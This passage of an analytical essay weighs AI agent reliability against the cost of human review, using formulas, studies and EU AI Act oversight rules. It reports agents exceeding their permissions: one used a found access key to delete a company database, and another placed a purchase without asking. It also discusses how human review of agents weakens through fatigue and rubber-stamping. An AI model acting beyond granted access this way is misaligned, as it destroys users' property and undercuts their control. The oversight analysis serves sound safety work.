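Incident counts can't isolate the model's contribution, so it makes sense to test the model directly. An average score is not enough, because two agents with the same average can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them.

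The team ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, renamed data fields and made the agent's tools fail at random. They then calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For one of the consistency measures, each task gets a score of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and another solves every task three times out of five. Both are 60% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has 0.04.

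Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and many still did worse when only the wording of a request changed. The newer models were better at judging how confident to be.

However, the overall reliability score leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately so that averaging doesn't hide rare disasters. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violation, then subtract the result from one. This is nearly the same structure as the harm formula. The newest models did markedly better on safety. They broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.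 The study is therefore evidence that harmful errors became rarer on a fixed set of tasks, even though the agents' behavior remained hard to predict.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the errors that matter most. Five runs of 26 tasks are only 130 attempts, and an error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of not appearing. A language model judged the violations, and its mistakes could also affect the comparison.

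Inconsistency affects harm because it affects what people delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. A user who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing five successes and may then let it run alone. It would then fail about ten times in the next 100 runs. If the agent always failed at one kind of task in ten, the user would find out the first time they tried that kind and do that work themselves. The two agents have the same accuracy, but the inconsistent one would probably cause more harm.

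### Data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is how much people use AI for advice and how much for action, measured the same way every year. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted about 250,000 conversations by how much the person took part. The person led in 72%, and the AI did all or nearly all of the work in 18.2%. But an AI that writes a whole slide deck by itself is still only giving advice if a person decides what to do with it, so a count used to estimate harm needs to separate actions from text.

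*How are AI agents used?* (2026) comes closer by tracking downloads of about 177,000 tools that people can connect to agents. Tools that change something, rather than only look things up, made up 27% of downloads in January 2025 and 65% in February 2026. With the invented costs of $1 and $50, a shift of that size in actual use would multiply the average cost of an error by about 2.3. But people may download a tool and never use it, so the shift in actual use could be smaller or larger.

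Even in public code, agents' work is hard to count. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 28,154 code changes by Claude Code when they searched for its account name, and 850,157 when they also searched for the signatures it leaves in messages. Dividing incidents by the smaller number would give a rate 30 times too high. A false trend could also appear if developers switched to a tool that leaves fewer traces.

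Incident records would need to state how much autonomy the system had. The OECD has begun to add this, on a scale from no action to acting without a person. A language model writes the labels, and only seven of 16 entries dated November 9 and 10, 2026, had one. One entry describes an employee in South Korea who uploaded officials' photographs to ChatGPT. The model labeled it "low-action autonomy", although ChatGPT had taken no action in the leak.

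Recording near misses, meaning errors that do no harm, would let a company separate the error rate from the chance that an error does harm. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 errors in one year, of which 20 do harm, and 500 errors in the next, of which 25 do harm. Harmful incidents rise by 25%. From a log of all errors, the company can see that the model made half as many errors but that the share doing harm rose from 2% to 5%, so it should look at its reviews and permissions. Without a record of near misses, it might replace the model instead.

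A developer could get the remaining figures from a controlled test, running the old and new models on the same tasks, each with and without human approval. The test would give four figures for harm per task. Together with the amount of use in each mode, these are enough to calculate how much of the change in harm came from model reliability and how much from changes in use. The developer would have to run the test before retiring the old model.

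### Why better models get more freedom

People let a model do more because it makes fewer mistakes, so the error rate and the mix of use don't change independently. The Kitagawa method divides the rise in harm between the two changes, but even with perfect data it doesn't show whether one caused the other.

In the example, the better model's effect on harm depends on why users moved to autonomous work, and the data are the same either way. If they moved only because the new model was better, then without it they would have kept 90% of tasks advisory and harm would have stayed at $23.6 million, so the better model added $17.6 million of harm. If they would have moved anyway, perhaps because a company had changed a default setting, harm with the old model would have reached $82.4 million, so the better model prevented $41.2 million.

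Real cases probably involve changes in both reliability and use. Codex's rapid growth in February 2026 followed a new model, but OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) dates that growth from the launch of a desktop app the same month. With Claude Code, growing trust may explain some of the longer turns, but the later switch to automatic review was Anthropic's decision.

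The more autonomy users give a model as it improves, the less the improvement reduces harm. With the same invented costs, halving the error rate from 4% to 2% lowers total harm only if the autonomous share stays below about 22%. Above that, the harm added by greater autonomy exceeds the harm prevented by fewer errors. Users may also check the work less carefully as they see fewer mistakes, which would raise the $50 figure.

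Automating more as AI fails less often isn't necessarily a mistake. Srivastava and Sah show that the level of automation with the lowest total cost, including labour, rises as the failure rate falls. A company might accept more harm from errors because it saves far more on wages, although the people harmed may not share in the savings. The error rate can therefore affect how much a company automates even if, as Srivastava and Sah assume, automation doesn't affect the error rate.

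Users' trust can also fall. After a widely reported deletion, many users might go back to approving every command. Harm would then drop for a while even if the model's reliability had not changed.

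## Deciding how much autonomy to allow

A user who approves every command spends most of that effort on harmless ones. The user can instead apply the harm formula to decide which actions to check.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent's next action has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and a wrong action that goes through costs $L$ on average. A review costs $C$ and stops a share $c$ of the errors. The expected loss is $pL$ without a review and $C + p(1-c)L$ with one, so the review is cheaper when

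$$p \times c \times L > C.$$

If 1% of actions are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and a review takes 50 cents' worth of time, checking pays when the loss exceeds

$$\frac{\$0.50}{0.01 \times 0.8} = \$62.50.$$

At those rates, at least if money is the only concern, someone should check a $500 payment but not the $31 grocery order that OpenAI's Operator placed without asking.

Weather forecasters have long used a similar rule, the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model to AI answers and assumes that a review catches every fault. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss the fault would cause, but not when it costs 40%.

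Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the error rate before review, $p$, with the rate that remains afterwards, $r_H$. Review is worthwhile when $p - r_H > C/L$. If it leaves as many errors as before, it isn't worthwhile, however large the loss from an error. In the study of skin-disease questions, doctors with the AI's help were wrong more often than the AI alone, so having a doctor review its answers would have increased the loss even if the review were free.

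### How long to look

A reviewer also has to decide how much time to spend. In *Queue & AI* (2026), the chance that an error escapes falls exponentially with review time $t$, from $p$ to $pe^{-\kappa t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. If a minute of review costs $\theta$, the total cost is $\theta t + pe^{-\kappa t}L$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best time:

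$$t^* = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\kappa p L}{\theta}.$$

If the best review time comes out negative, the reviewer should skip the review. Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute and catches 80% of errors in 30 seconds, which makes $\kappa$ about 3.2 per minute. If the AI makes an error 1% of the time, the best review time is 13 seconds when an error would lose $62.50, 65 seconds when it would lose $1,000, and 108 seconds when it would lose $10,000. The best review time therefore rises only about eightfold when the potential loss rises 160-fold.

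The paper's $\theta$ is the cost of making other tasks wait, so it rises when the reviewer has a backlog. If a review costs 50 cents and the delay to other tasks costs another $1.50, the threshold in the simple rule rises from $62.50 to $250.

AI reviewers may not adjust their effort this smoothly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude checked drafts by another AI. The prompt gave 3 minutes as the time needed to look up a figure and 10 hours as the time lost to a missed error, which made a full check worthwhile once the error rate passed 4.5%. In almost every review, Claude checked either nothing or everything, switching near that rate. An AI reviewer given too low an estimate of the error rate would presumably check nothing.

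Review isn't always the cheapest way to reduce errors. In a test on 20 sets of documents, having a cheaper model write drafts for review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model do the work alone, and no errors got through with either method.

### Backups and tired reviewers

Better recovery lowers $L$. Suppose repairing a deleted folder costs $20 and losing it for good costs $2,000. If the owner can recover it 90% of the time, the average loss is $218 and a check is worth its cost. At 99%, the average loss is about $40 and it isn't. Checking and not checking cost the same at a recovery rate of about 98%, so a good backup can replace the reviewer for this kind of action, but not for an email to a customer.

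Reviewer fatigue raises the threshold. If a tired reviewer catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, it rises from $62.50 to $250. A better model also raises it. If one action in 1,000 contains an error, the threshold is $625, or $1,250 if the reviewer becomes less alert and catches only 40% of errors. A higher threshold means fewer checks are worth their cost, but the actions may still be unsafe.

### From one action to a whole system

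Applying the rule to each action separately can give the wrong answer, because a reviewer's catch rate depends on how much else they have to check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 100 could each lose $1,000 and 900 could each lose $70, all above the $62.50 threshold.

| What the reviewer checks | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
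| The 100 costly actions | 80% | $800 | $50 | $750 |
| All 1,000, without tiring | 80% | $1,304 | $500 | $804 |
| All 1,000, while tiring | 40% | $652 | $500 | $152 |

Checking everything is slightly better if the reviewer stays alert and much worse if checking everything halves the catch rate.

Errors can also build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the cost per action for an agent that takes a share $a$ of its actions without review:

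$$T(a) = C(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a).$$

Here $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and $\beta$ measures how much that harm grows as more of the other actions also go unreviewed. If $\beta$ is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything when $h$ exceeds $C$ and nothing otherwise. If $\beta$ is positive and $h$ is less than $C$, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

$$a^* = \frac{C-h}{2\beta h},$$

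up to a maximum of 1. In the book's examples, this share is 78% when the harm is about a third of the cost of a review, but only 8% when it is four-fifths. The rule for single actions would leave everything unreviewed in both cases. The formula assumes perfect reviews and treats all actions alike, so a supervisor who can pick out the riskiest actions should do better.

The loss from a single step is also hard to estimate. At PocketOS, an agent's search for an access key did no damage by itself, but the agent then used the key to delete the database. A company that counts only its own losses will set $L$ too low when customers or strangers are also harmed.

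### The automation level with the lowest cost

Srivastava and Sah add up the costs for a whole system. The total cost per decision at automation level $A$ is

$$TC(A) = C_{\text{auto}}(A) + C_{\text{oversight}}(A) + p \times q(A) \times s,$$

which covers running the system, paying people to oversee it, and the expected harm. At the cheapest level between the extremes, $A^*$, the saving from slightly more automation equals the extra harm:

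$$-\left[C'_{\text{auto}}(A^*) + C'_{\text{oversight}}(A^*)\right] = p \times s \times q'(A^*).$$

Suppose the bank with 3% errors and $50,000 per harmful error spends $200(1-A)^2$ dollars per decision on running and overseeing the system, and that $q(A) = A^2$. Both curves are invented for illustration. The best level of autonomy is then 0.12, with a total cost of $176 per decision, of which $21 is harm. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.3%, the best level rises to 0.57 and the total cost falls to $86, but the harm more than doubles to $49.

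Srivastava and Sah show that $A^*$ is the level with the lowest total cost if the costs and the propagation probability are smooth and convex, meaning that each further step of automation saves no more than the one before and adds at least as much harm. They don't show that $A^*$ lies between 0 and 1. The total cost is lowest with full automation if every step saves more than it adds in harm, and with no automation if every step saves less.

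The convexity condition looks doubtful for supervision. A Level 2 driver who has stopped watching the road still has to sit in the car but prevents few crashes. If most of the protection disappears once attention slips, harm rises steeply at first and then levels off, and a half-supervised system could be worse than either full supervision or none. Srivastava and Sah leave the shape of the curve open, and one option they suggest is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and so isn't convex throughout. Their score for who makes the decision also takes only three values, so the costs can't change smoothly with it.

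In practice, it is easier to compare the few autonomy modes available. In one example, review costs a bank $100,000 a month and stops 21 harmful errors, or about $4,760 per error stopped. Review would still save slightly more than it costs if the estimated loss of $50,000 per error were ten times too high.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They grouped claims about agents from product marketing, surveys, news reports and research under 14 values, and judged how each is affected as users hand over control. They found that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency, and concluded that it raises the risks to safety, security and privacy.

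Their best argument is that nobody can put a ceiling on $L$ when an agent writes its own code, because it can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. If developers control the code an agent can run, they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The threshold rule also favors human review at such stakes. If an error would cost $1 billion, a 50-cent review that catches 80% of errors pays even if only one action in a billion is wrong.

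The argument is weaker for everyday agents, because Mitchell and colleagues list risks without estimating how likely or how large they are. They also define full autonomy inconsistently. In their table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents even when the user approves every command. In the text they add "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a test environment. The narrower definition is much easier to defend.

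### Against approving every step

Anthropic objects to rules requiring people to approve every action, which it says "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This is consistent with the threshold rule, since most of an agent's actions, such as reading a file, put far less than $62.50 at risk. Approving them uses up attention the reviewer needs for the few riskier ones.

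Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from having fewer mandatory approvals. Its evidence also comes mostly from software, which it acknowledges is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test the result. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Instead of mandatory approvals, Anthropic prefers that people watch agents and step in when needed, but this doesn't help against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

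Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. An agent that edits files freely but waits for a person to agree before doing anything irreversible would avoid needless approvals and still leave people in control.

### Certifying autonomy level by level

Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy, from operator to observer, at which an agent may work. An independent body would issue them, perhaps a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool that can change a database would have to renew the certificate.

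A certificate would record information that tests of the model alone miss. Feng and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks often focus on whether a model can complete a dangerous task by itself, but a model that needs only a click of approval may be just as risky.

The suggested test fits the proposal less well. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add more user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its capability, and Feng and colleagues insist that capability and autonomy are separate. A very capable agent designed to consult its user might succeed alone and be rated at the top level of autonomy. Products with a choice of modes raise another problem. A certificate for Claude Code, for example, would have to describe its most permissive mode.

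*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) also proposes that independent bodies certify AI systems, but mainly to decide who may use them. Long-running agents with authority to take external actions would move towards the most restricted tier, even if their abilities alone would put them in a less restricted one.

### When people make more mistakes

Keeping a person in charge also does harm if the person makes more errors than the AI system would. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is the best evidence that this can happen. Suppose a person makes errors in 4% of tasks, an AI system in 1%, and each error costs $100. The person's errors then cost $4 per task and the system's cost $1. Adding a 50-cent human review that catches 80% of the system's errors lowers the total to 70 cents per task, so using both is cheapest. If the reviewer catches only 20%, the total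 is $1.30, and the system is cheaper without review.

Mitchell and colleagues mention the view that powerful AI could offset human error, but their reply, that people should always keep some control, restates their position without comparing error rates. A stronger reply is that people mostly make different mistakes at different times, while every copy of a system can make the same mistake at once. A system with a good average record may therefore still cause a rare but very large loss. An organisation also needs evidence of the system's error rate before removing human control, and supervised use is one of the few safe ways to get it.

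### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and hiring, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. The system's maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

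The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, citing delays to the technical standards that companies need. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The data-protection rules behind the SCHUFA ruling already limit decisions that a machine makes alone.

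Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it is compatible with Anthropic's position, but it also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A bank could give a trained loan officer full authority to overrule the software, and the officer could still approve everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when the advice was wrong. Regulators could learn more by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch, which Article 14 doesn't require.

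The Act's high-risk rules also wouldn't cover many of the losses that agents have caused. General software work isn't a listed use, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.
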